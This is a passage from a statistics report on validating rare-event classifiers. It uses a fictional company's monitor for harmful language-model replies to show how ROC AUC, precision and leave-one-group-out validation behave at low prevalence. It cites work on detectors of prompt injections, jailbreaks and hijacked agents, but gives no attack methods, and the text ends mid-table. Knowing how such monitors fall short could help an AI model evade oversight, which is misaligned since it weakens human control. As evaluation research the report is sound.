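# Validating rare-event classifiers for populations unlike the test groups

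## The validation problem and its basic measures

A rare-event classifier is a program that separates a small class of cases that someone wants to find from a much larger class of all other cases. Hospitals use them to screen for uncommon diseases, banks to catch fraudulent payments, and AI companies to find the few harmful exchanges among millions of ordinary ones. Validating a classifier means estimating how well it will work on cases its developers have not seen. The developers can only base this estimate on data they already have, but the classifier will be used on people, places or products that may be quite different from those in the data.

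Suppose a company runs a language model, a system that writes text in reply to requests. About one reply in 10,000 contains usable instructions for breaking into a computer network. The company wants to catch those replies with a *monitor*, a classifier that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags suspected harm. Its engineers have twelve datasets of 2,000 replies each, half of them harmful. They test the monitor only on datasets they did not use to train it, and it scores well, with a ROC AUC (explained below) of 0.99. They then use it on a new product, a coding assistant that writes a million replies a week. The company needs to know how many harmful replies the monitor will catch there and how many harmless ones someone will have to read.

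The company is fictional, but its rate of harmful replies is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and warns that such estimates may change materially as OpenAI's methods mature. OpenAI also tests its models before release on conversations selected because they are likely to go wrong, and it notes that error rates on these do not represent average production traffic. Error rates on the twelve half-harmful datasets don't either. The engineers didn't use raw traffic because they would have had to label some 120 million replies to find 12,000 harmful ones.

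### Events, thresholds and alarms

An *event* is a case of the rare class, here a harmful reply. Every other case is a *non-event*. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, similarly use "event" for the disease or health state that a clinical model should predict. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are events. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the coding assistant's first week has 100 events and 999,900 non-events.

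Most classifiers give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a *threshold*. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor at Google DeepMind that works this way. The monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. When the probe's score for a request exceeds the threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing its answer.

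Wherever the threshold lies, every case falls into one of four piles. A flagged event is a true positive (TP) and a missed event a false negative (FN). A flagged non-event is a false positive (FP), and a non-event that passes is a true negative (TN). Three ratios of these counts, with the formulas that Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out, carry most of the argument about rare events:

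- *Recall* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of events that the classifier flags. Other names are sensitivity and true-positive rate.
- *False-positive rate* = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-events that it flags.
- *Precision* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are events. Medical writers call it positive predictive value.

The *operating point* is the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use. Suppose the company's threshold gives a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and both rates stay the same for the coding assistant. In the first week the monitor flags 83 of the 100 harmful replies and 9,999 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 83 out of 10,082, or 0.8%, and a reviewer reads about 120 harmless replies for each harmful one. On the twelve test datasets, the same rates gave a precision of almost 99% (9,960 true alarms and 120 false ones) because half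 of the cases were events.

Whether 120 to one is tolerable depends on the consequences of the errors. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a threshold should be based on those consequences and not on a statistical optimum. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its commonly recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that removes a cancer. Reading a harmless reply is much less serious than having an unnecessary operation, so the owner of a monitor may well accept a worse ratio. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless traffic.

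The count also depends on the *alarm unit*, which is what a single alarm covers: a request, a conversation or a whole task. OpenAI gives the psychosis and mania figure in two units, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of the users active in a given week. A system that raises one alarm per user therefore works at seven times the prevalence of a system that raises one per message. A user who sends fifty harmless messages also gives the monitor fifty chances to err, so the false-positive rate will differ between the two systems and is little help in estimating workload unless its unit is stated.

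### The two curves

A developer who has not yet settled on a threshold can look at all of them together. The *ROC curve* (short for receiver operating characteristic, a name from wartime radar work) plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. If the scores of events and non-events follow two bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.99 under the ROC curve fixes the whole trade-off. Three possible thresholds for the coding assistant would then give these weekly counts:

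| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful replies caught, of 100 | Harmless replies flagged, of 999,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 83% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

*ROC AUC* is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random event scores higher than a random non-event, with ties counting half. The coding assistant's first week has 100 harmful replies and 999,900 harmless ones, which form just under 100 million pairs. An AUC of 0.99 means that the harmful reply scores higher in about 99 million of these pairs and the harmless reply in about one million. A useless classifier has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

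The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the ovarian model's AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Similarly, if a monitor's scores all fall when it moves to a new product, its AUC can stay at 0.99 even though it stops raising alarms.

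The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. In the table, precision is 5.5% at 58% recall, 0.8% at 83% and 0.2% at 95%. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that a random classifier always has the same diagonal ROC curve, but its baseline on the precision-recall curve is the prevalence. For the coding assistant that baseline is 0.01%, so a monitor that picked a random tenth of all replies would flag 10 harmful ones and 99,990 harmless ones. A precision of 0.8% is eighty times the baseline, but more than 99% of the flagged replies are still harmless, so a monitor can have both a high AUC and a low precision.

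### Leaving out one group at a time

All these measures need test cases, and how the engineers choose those cases matters as much as which measure they use. A *group* is a set of cases with a common source, such as one patient, hospital, dataset or user. *Leave-one-group-out validation* trains on all groups but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each group. For the twelve datasets, it works as follows.

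1. The engineers mark every reply with the dataset it came from.
2. They set the first dataset aside and train the monitor on the 22,000 replies in the other eleven. Whatever else they estimate from data, such as the scaling of the inputs, the selection of features or the threshold, they also take from those eleven. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation*, a tutorial on health records, stress this point, because a scaling factor computed on all the data leaks information about the test cases into training.
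3. They score the 2,000 replies in the first dataset and note the recall, false-positive rate and AUC.
4. They discard that monitor, put the first dataset back, set the second aside and start afresh, until each dataset has served once as the test.
5. They combine the twelve results, and train the monitor that they will actually deploy on all twelve datasets.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, states the procedure for detectors of malicious prompts. Given datasets *D*₁, …, *D*ₖ, the procedure trains a classifier on every dataset except *Dᵢ*, then computes the chosen measure on *Dᵢ* to get the result for that dataset.

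Combining the results in the last step requires care. *Within-group AUC* compares events with non-events inside one group, and the engineers can average it over the groups. *Pooled AUC* combines the cases from all groups and compares every event with every non-event. In leave-one-group-out validation, the pooled scores come from different classifiers, one for each round, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. For this reason, the developers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, warn against using such pooled predictions to measure how well a model generalises.

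Often, though, a group has no AUC to average, because AUC needs at least one event and one non-event. The scikit-learn developers note that with rare classes a test set may contain no events. If one reply in 10,000 is an event in ordinary traffic, a group of 5,000 replies drawn from it has about a 61% chance of containing none. Curated datasets can also lack one of the classes. Of the 17 datasets Fomin tests on, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a within-group AUC exists only for the other six. His overall AUC is pooled, and many of its pairs compare a malicious prompt from one source with a benign prompt from another.

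### What a record-wise split does instead

In a *record-wise split*, the engineers shuffle all 24,000 replies regardless of group, train on, say, 80% of them and test on the rest. Every dataset then contributes replies to both the training set and the test set.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary study of four people, each measured ten times. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. An algorithm has to tell from walking speed who is ill. When it is tested on someone who was not in its training data, it misclassifies the slow healthy walker and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%. Under a record-wise split, the training data usually include other measurements of the same person, so the algorithm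 can learn that whoever walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and its accuracy reaches 100%. It does this by recognising the four people in the study, which does not help it diagnose anyone else.

Formatting can reveal which dataset an example came from. Fomin describes a classifier that uses the formatting of a collection of attack prompts and a collection of office emails to separate "malicious" from "benign" without learning anything about attacks. In his experiments, the AUC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training.

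A split by group is not always right, however. Saeb and colleagues argue that the split should match the intended use, so that the test data relate to the training data as future cases will. A model that tracks one patient's illness will be used on that patient again, so it makes sense to test it on later records from people already in the training data. A similar test would suit a model that monitors a fixed set of long-standing customers. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Little argues that a grouped split leaves an important problem unsolved even when users are new. He distinguishes the claim that such a split mimics use from the claim that it correctly estimates the error in use.

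### Choosing the group

Published work often says "subject-wise" where this report uses "group", and the subject need not be a person. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* gives the example of a patient with several samples, and also suggests using the year of collection as the group. Each choice of group tests a different kind of novelty. When the groups are patients, the test shows how the classifier performs on a new person in a familiar hospital, where the staff, equipment and coding habits stay the same. When the groups are hospitals, those change too, so a classifier that passes the test on new patients can still fail this one. When the groups are countries, the treatment guidelines and the mix of diseases may also change.

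The range is just as wide for monitors. *Gate AI* (2026), a preprint on a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (inputs that hijack a language model or get it to ignore its safety rules), applies several splits to one system. Its headline result comes from a record-wise split of 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. A parallel run keeps near-duplicates and variants of one parent prompt on the same side of the split, which tests the detector on new prompts from familiar benchmarks. A further check leaves out whole benchmarks. The detector uses a single threshold throughout, chosen to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%. That cap would still allow 9,999 false alarms a week for the coding assistant.

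Fomin also leaves out whole categories of attack, so that no dataset of the same kind remains in training. Kramár and colleagues vary the product surface (the form in which people use the model) and the attacker. They train on short inputs and some conversations of several turns, and reserve very long inputs, known jailbreaks, and attacks found by an automated search for testing. They split the data once instead of rotating through all the groups, but the logic is the same. The long inputs test the probe on a new product surface, and the automated attacks test it on a new attacker.

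### Three separate questions

The company with the coding assistant can now break its uncertainty into parts, but its AUC of 0.99 doesn't measure the reviewers' workload. That workload depends on precision at one operating point, with alarms counted in one unit. AUC isn't tied to a single threshold and doesn't account for prevalence.

The assistant is a new source of data, so holding out whole datasets imitates the monitor's actual use more closely than shuffling replies before splitting them. But if the assistant is new because its sessions are long, and all twelve datasets consist of short exchanges, holding out each dataset in turn never tests the monitor on a long session.

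The company also needs to know whether the *target population*, the population on which it will use the monitor, resembles the groups it tested. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data used for training and testing and the data encountered in use. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on data from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, on people from another place, time or setting where the model might be used. Leave-one-group-out validation lies somewhere between the two, since each left-out group is new to the classifier but comes from a collection that the developers put together. None of the twelve datasets comes from the coding assistant. To apply a result to the assistant, the company needs some reason to think that the assistant's traffic differs from the datasets no more than they differ from one another, so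 it has to examine that traffic.

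## What theory says about ROC AUC when events are rare

Unlike AUC, precision depends on how common events are, so when events are rare, a monitor with an AUC of 0.99 can still raise 120 false alarms for each true one.

### The precision formula

Suppose a classifier screens *N* cases at prevalence *p*. There are *Np* events, and it flags recall × *Np* of them. There are *N*(1 − *p*) non-events, and it flags false-positive rate × *N*(1 − *p*) of those. When the true alarms are divided by all alarms, *N* cancels out, which leaves:

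precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Take a monitor slightly better than the coding assistant's, with a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. It reads a million replies, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful replies and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. At other prevalences the same two rates give very different results:

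| Prevalence | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see what would help. The ratio of true to false alarms equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). For this monitor, the first factor is 90 and the second is 1/9,999, so there is one true alarm for every 111 false ones. Perfect recall would improve that only to one in 100. Large gains require a lower false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be true at 90% recall, the false-positive rate has to fall from 1% to 0.009%, or 90 false alarms per million replies.

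Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied the formula to a newer kind of monitor. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in what the tools return. One of their detectors has an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, with 12.2 false alarms for each true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The precision figures in those papers therefore apply to settings where at least about one session in six is an attack.

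The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes, but they may not, because the non-events can change too. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are hard to distinguish from attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### Why AUC does not register the false alarms

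AUC compares one event with one non-event at a time, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, illustrates this with one classifier and two sets of patients. Both sets contain the same 100 events, but the second has nineteen times as many non-events, which lowers the prevalence from 50% to 5%. The ROC curve does not change. Precision at the chosen threshold drops from 94.4% to 47.2%, and average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, drops from 0.918 to 0.463.

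AUC is also the equally weighted average of recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so most of the weight falls on thresholds nobody would use. Thresholds with a false-positive rate above 1% get 99% of the weight, and each of them would raise more than 9,999 false alarms on a million replies. Half of the weight falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all harmless replies.

In the worked example, only a small part of the curve matters in practice. Suppose again that the scores of harmful and harmless replies follow two bell curves of equal width. A recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% means that the centres are 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(3.61/√2), or about 0.995, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To get a precision of 50%, the company has to raise the threshold until it flags as many harmful replies as harmless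 ones. Recall is then about 36%, with 36 harmful and 36 harmless replies flagged per million.

Thresholds at least that strict take up the leftmost 0.0036% of the ROC plot. If the monitor failed completely there, ranking 36 harmless replies above every harmful one, its AUC would fall by only about 0.00001. A monitor with 50% precision and 90% recall would need an AUC of about 0.9998. Cutting false alarms from 111 per true alarm to one therefore adds only 0.005 to the AUC. With few events in the test, chance can easily produce a difference of that size. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that random scores can reach an AUC of about 0.75 by chance in a single run.

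Adding non-events to a test set leaves the AUC unchanged only if they resemble the non-events already there. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, demonstrated this on a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added non-events drawn at random from the existing ones, the AUC did not change. When they added copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, the AUC rose towards 1, while the area under the precision-recall curve stayed the same. Similarly, the company could raise its AUC by adding a million one-word greetings to its test set, without eliminating any false alarms. A high AUC on ordinary traffic may therefore partly reflect how much of that traffic is trivial.

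### The dispute over precision-recall curves

The usual remedy is to look at precision and recall instead. In an early and influential paper, *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) warned that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" of an algorithm when one class is much larger than the other. With a huge number of non-events, thousands of extra false alarms barely change the false-positive rate but greatly reduce precision.

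They also proved that, on a given dataset, a classifier's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same counts of true and false alarms, and that one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. The choice of plot can therefore change which classifier looks better only when the curves cross.

When two classifiers' ROC curves cross, ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) can favour different classifiers. Davis and Goadrich constructed a case with 20 events and 2,000 non-events. Classifier I ranks more than half of the events very high but does poorly on the rest, while classifier II does better further down the list. ROC AUC favours classifier II, by 0.875 to 0.813, but PR AUC favours classifier I, by 0.514 to 0.038. Someone who can only check the top few cases should prefer classifier I.

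Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same conflict in real data. They compared five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes, in a worm genome with 111 events and 13,444 non-events. RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, but a PR AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best PR AUC, 0.106, with a ROC AUC of 0.772. They also simulated two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8, one of which ranked many more events at the top. For the other, the point on the ROC curve at 50% recall corresponded to a precision of about 75% when events and non-events were equally common, and about 25% when there were ten non-events per event. They concluded that ROC plots can mislead people about how reliable a classifier's alarms are.

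Richardson and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similar simulations. They tested three classifiers of different quality at ratios of one event to 1, 9 and 99 non-events. Each classifier's median ROC AUC stayed constant, and so did their ranking. In their view, the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from any point on it. PR AUC, by contrast, depends on both the quality of the classifier and the prevalence of events in the dataset. They could not remove the effect of prevalence by subtracting the baseline, dividing by it or rescaling, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

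Both sides agree on the arithmetic. Saito and Rehmsmeier want a plot that shows readers how far to trust an alarm, while Richardson and colleagues want a number that describes the classifier wherever it is used. Both have a point in the coding assistant example. ROC AUC doesn't show the company how many alarms will be false, but neither would a PR AUC from twelve datasets in which half the examples are harmful, and that PR AUC would be far higher than the one in actual use.

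A PR AUC can be adjusted to the target population, though. Abbasi and colleagues take recall and the false-positive rate at every threshold from the test data, put the expected prevalence into the precision formula, and average the results. The company could do this with a prevalence of one in 10,000. Another proposal is to rescale both axes into "precision gain" and "recall gain" to remove the dependence on prevalence. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) includes the area under that curve, but its developers report a problem with the original way of calculating it.

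### How the two areas weigh a mistake

Many researchers took the argument for precision-recall curves to mean that PR AUC is the better number for comparing models whenever events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute that. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Take the score of each event in turn, use it as the threshold *t*, and average over all events:

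- ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)
- PR AUC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*t*) / flag rate(*t*)]

FPR is the false-positive rate, and the flag rate is the share of all cases that score above *t*. Apart from prevalence, which is the same for every model tested on a dataset, the only difference is dividing by the flag rate.

In the worked example, the threshold with 90% recall has a false-positive rate of 1% and a flag rate of just over 1%. The threshold with 36% recall has a false-positive rate of 0.0036% and a flag rate of 0.0072%. The ROC average uses the false-positive rates directly, so false alarms near the top of the list have little effect on it. Dividing them by the flag rates gives 0.99 and 0.5, so false alarms near the top then have a large effect.

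McDermott and colleagues then consider the smallest possible improvement to a model's ranking. They define a *mistake* as an event ranked directly below a non-event, which is corrected by swapping the two. Every correction raises ROC AUC by the same amount, one divided by the number of pairs of one event and one non-event, which is about 0.00000001 for the million replies. PR AUC rises more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. If a harmless reply is first and a harmful one second, swapping them adds 0.005. Moving the 90th harmful reply up one place from around position 10,089 adds about 0.000000009, less than a five-hundred-thousandth as much.

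The theorem states that, for every possible ranking, correcting a mistake near the top raises PR AUC more than correcting one lower down. This is slightly too strong if PR AUC is calculated as average precision. Suppose a list has ten non-events at the top, then ten events, one non-event and a last event. Swapping the first event with the non-event just above it raises precision at that event from 1/11 to 1/10, a gain of 0.009. Doing the same for the last event raises precision there from 11/22 to 11/21, a gain of 0.024. The theorem does hold when precision declines from the top of the list downwards, as it usually does for a useful classifier, so the practical conclusion still holds.

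Because PR AUC gives more weight to the top of the list, it can also favour some groups over others. If events are much more common in one group than another, cases from the first group will tend to have higher scores. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting case for two groups, assuming that the model is calibrated in the group where events are rarer, so that a score of 0.2 there corresponds to a 20% chance of an event. As events in that group become vanishingly rare, the mistake whose correction would most raise PR AUC almost certainly involves only cases from the other group.

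They tested this with simulated scores for two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an initial ROC AUC of about 0.85. In the more realistic version, a program made 15 slightly shuffled copies of the ranking in each of 25 rounds and kept the best one. Both groups improved when it chose by ROC AUC, but when it chose by PR AUC, the group with more events improved and the other got worse. On four real datasets, with models compared by sex and by race, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The effect grew as the prevalences moved apart (a rank correlation of 0.905), but the correlation is based on only eight comparisons.

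If harmful requests are a hundred times as common on one of a company's products as on another, choosing between monitors by a PR AUC pooled over both could select the one that works best on the first product, even if it works poorly on the second. Calculating PR AUC separately for each product would avoid this.

McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, for screening where a miss does great harm, and for distributing scarce help fairly among groups. They recommend PR AUC where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. A monitor with a small review team is similar in that nobody will read past the top of its list, but it usually has to serve many kinds of users.

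They also traced how the broader claim spread. They used a language model to help search over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call PR AUC superior for rare events. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that never make the claim. Papers most often misattribute it to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended precision-recall curves but not the area under them.

Most later authors take a middle position. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They object that PR AUC leaves out true negatives, which are usually important in medicine, but add that no ROC AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, accepts that neither ROC AUC nor PR AUC is always preferable and warns that neither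 shows the burden of false alarms. However, *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, still repeats the older advice, describing ROC AUC as potentially misleading and citing Saito and Rehmsmeier for the superiority of PR AUC.

ROC AUC measures how well a classifier separates events from non-events, whatever their proportions, while PR AUC measures how free from false alarms the upper part of its ranking is at one particular prevalence. Someone who has to staff a review team needs a measure that also accounts for how they will use the alarms.

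### Measures tied to a particular use

*Partial AUC* averages the true-positive rate only over false-positive rates below a cap. Richardson and colleagues use a cap of 10% and rescale the result so that a random classifier still gets 0.5. The resulting score distinguishes Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated classifiers, which the full AUC does not. Like the full AUC, it does not depend on prevalence.

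The cap on the false-positive rate has to suit the use, and 10% is far too high for very rare events. Richardson and colleagues suggest it for a laboratory that can test 100 antibodies out of 100,000, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, almost 10,000 useless antibodies would pass. A cap of 0.1% would be closer to what the laboratory can test. With this cap, the monitor in the worked example has an average recall of about 60%, which is a better guide to its usefulness than an AUC of 0.995. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUC altogether. They argue that a tolerable false-positive rate cannot be fixed in advance, because it depends on prevalence and on the recall achieved at that rate.

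*Recall at a fixed false-positive rate* is measured at one rate, whereas AUC averages recall over all of them. The monitor in the worked example has a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 70% at 0.1%, but another monitor with an equally high AUC could do much worse at either rate. The measure suits a company that knows its traffic well enough to work out how many false alarms a given rate will produce. It assumes that the threshold will give the same false-positive rate in use as in the test. Very low rates are hard to measure. The company's twelve datasets contain 12,000 harmless replies, so at a false-positive rate of 0.01% it would expect about one false alarm in the entire test.

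*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) measures recall under a limit on the share of alarms that are false. The monitor in the worked example would have a recall of 36% if at most half of its alarms could be false. This measure is closer to what a reviewer experiences, but it depends on prevalence, so the result does not carry over to a product where events are rarer.

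*Precision at a fixed review budget* is the share of harmful cases among the highest-scoring cases that people have time to read. If reviewers read the top 500 replies out of each million, the monitor in the worked example gives them about 61 harmful ones, a precision of 12%. They would find about 40 with a budget of 100 and about 90 with a budget of 10,000. The team doesn't need a threshold, but it does have to wait for a batch to rank, so the measure doesn't suit a monitor that has to stop a reply before the user sees it. The team also reads 500 replies whether a week has 10 harmful ones or 1,000.

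Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend precision or recall at the number of cases people can act on, when that number is known in advance. When the number is limited but not yet known, they see a role for ROC AUC or PR AUC. They also repeat the statistician David Hand's criticism that, if scores are calibrated probabilities, ROC AUC amounts to an average misclassification loss over thresholds taken from the model's own scores. The scores then determine how much a miss counts against a false alarm, although the people who bear the consequences should make that decision.

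*Expected cost* makes that decision explicit. Count the cost of reading one harmless reply as 1 and the cost of missing a harmful one as *M*. Over the million replies, the monitor in the worked example costs 9,999 + 10*M* at its 1% threshold. The stricter threshold, with 36 true and 36 false alarms, costs 36 + 64*M*. The 1% threshold has the lower cost if *M* is above about 185, so the company should accept 9,999 false alarms if it thinks missing one harmful reply is worse than reading 185 harmless ones. Having no monitor costs 100*M*, so using the monitor at 1% is better than having none only if *M* is above 111.

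Accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right, is the special case in which *M* equals 1. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the company's monitor, so by this measure the company would do better to switch its monitor off. Even so, Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed for 2024.

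People rarely know *M* exactly. For the ovarian tumour model, doctors from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (accepting 19 unnecessary advanced operations per cancer removed) to 40% (accepting 1.5). Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend plotting *net benefit*, the true positives minus a penalty for false positives, across the range of reasonable thresholds, and reporting it alongside ROC AUC and a calibration check.

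Flores and colleagues calculate costs by assuming that prevalence is the same in use as in the test, which matters a great deal for a new product. If only one in 100,000 of the coding assistant's replies is harmful, then in every million replies the monitor catches 9 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor would then be worth running at that threshold only if missing a harmful reply were worse than reading 1,111 harmless ones, ten times the earlier figure.

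## What leave-one-group-out validation estimates

The company will deploy a monitor trained on all twelve datasets, not any of the classifiers from its twelve test rounds, and the monitor will classify traffic from a thirteenth source. The average of the twelve results therefore estimates something slightly different from what the company wants to know. How good that estimate is depends mainly on the number of datasets and how they were selected.

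### The estimand

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, worked out what this average describes. They assume that every source of data has its own parameters, which determine what its cases look like, and that the parameters of all sources are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A new case then comes about in two steps: a draw of a source, and a draw of a case from that source. Take *k* sources *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ, a training algorithm *A* and a loss *L*, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The expected result of leave-one-group-out validation is

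E[ *L*( *A*(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ₋₁)(*X*), *Y* ) ]

where the case *X*, with its true class *Y*, comes from a newly drawn source. In words, it is the average loss, on a new group drawn from the same population of groups, of a model trained on one group fewer than the developers have.

The proof assumes that the groups are interchangeable. Every round then has the same expected result as the round that leaves out the last group, and in that round the last group is a new draw. Geras and Sutton prove this for an average loss. AUC is not an average loss because it compares pairs of cases, but the same argument works for any number computed within a single held-out group. This includes the average of within-group AUCs, as long as every group has both events and non-events. The argument does not cover pooled AUC, which mixes cases from different rounds.

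Training on one group fewer usually makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. This hardly matters with twelve datasets, but with three hospitals each round leaves out a third of the hospitals. The expectation is also taken over training sets, so the result describes the company's method of building monitors rather than the particular monitor it ends up with. A record-wise split instead estimates the error on a new case from a source already in the training data.

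### Exchangeable groups

Groups are *exchangeable* if any reordering of them would have been equally probable. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) define *hierarchical exchangeability* as exchangeability both among the groups and among the cases inside each group. Their example is a study that samples classrooms in a city and then children in each classroom. The classrooms are exchangeable, but the children are not exchangeable across the whole study, because two children from the same classroom resemble each other more than two from different classrooms.

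For the company, the assumption would mean that someone given thirteen unlabelled piles of replies, twelve from the datasets and one from the coding assistant, could not tell which came from the assistant. That is false, because half the replies in each dataset are harmful and almost all of the assistant's are harmless. The company can instead make the weaker assumption that, apart from its prevalence of harmful replies, the assistant is one more draw from the same population of sources. That would be enough to estimate recall, the false-positive rate and within-group AUC, but not precision.

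Little's objection to grouped splits, mentioned in the first section, depends on whether records or patients are treated as exchangeable. He found that the distribution of one feature in a Parkinson's dataset differed significantly between each patient and the others. He concluded that leaving out a patient means training on one distribution and testing on another, so the result cannot be a consistent estimate of the error in use. His model treats every record, including future ones, as an independent draw from the same fixed mixture of patients. Under that assumption, a record-wise split is right. Saeb and colleagues instead treat the patients themselves as draws from a population. A test on new patients should then reflect the differences between patients, so the objection no longer applies.

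Saeb and colleagues, in their reply to Little, add the condition that the study recruits its subjects at random from the target population. They also concede that developers who keep adjusting a model after looking at the held-out results are using the test data, even if the algorithm never trains on them.

Little makes another point that holds under either model. If all the healthy subjects in a study are younger than the ill ones, a classifier can learn to detect age instead of illness, and leaving out one subject at a time will not reveal this. Likewise, if harmful replies are longer than harmless ones in all twelve datasets, a monitor that measures length will pass on each held-out dataset.

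### More records or more groups

Suppose ten hospitals test a classifier, and its true AUC varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each hospital measures its own AUC with a standard error of 0.02, because it has a limited number of patients. If the rounds were independent, the standard error of the average would be

√[(0.05² + 0.02²) / 10] = 0.017

If each hospital collected a hundred times as many records, its own error would shrink to 0.002, but the standard error of the average would only fall to 0.016. Adding ten hospitals, each with the original number of records, would reduce it to 0.012. More records make the estimates for hospitals already in the study more precise, but they provide no information about how other hospitals differ.

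Geras and Sutton's formula for the variance of the estimate has the same structure. One term, the variance of single errors, shrinks as the sources get larger. Another contains the covariance between errors from the same source, and adding records to each source does not remove it.

A group's size can also cause trouble if it is related to how hard its cases are to classify. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a group's size carries no information about the distribution of its cases. This assumption would fail if the largest hospitals had the most complicated patients. The choice of weights would then matter, because weighting hospitals equally estimates performance at a new hospital, whereas weighting them by number of cases estimates performance on a random patient from all hospitals combined.

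### Pooled and within-group AUC

Pooling can give a useless classifier a respectable AUC. Suppose group A has 1,000 events in 10,000 cases and group B has 10 in 10,000. A score gives every case in A the value 1 and every case in B the value 0. It cannot distinguish any event from any non-event in the same group, so its AUC is 0.50 within A and 0.50 within B. The pooled AUC compares all 1,010 events with all 18,990 non-events:

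| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Event from A, non-event from B | 9,990,000 | 1 |
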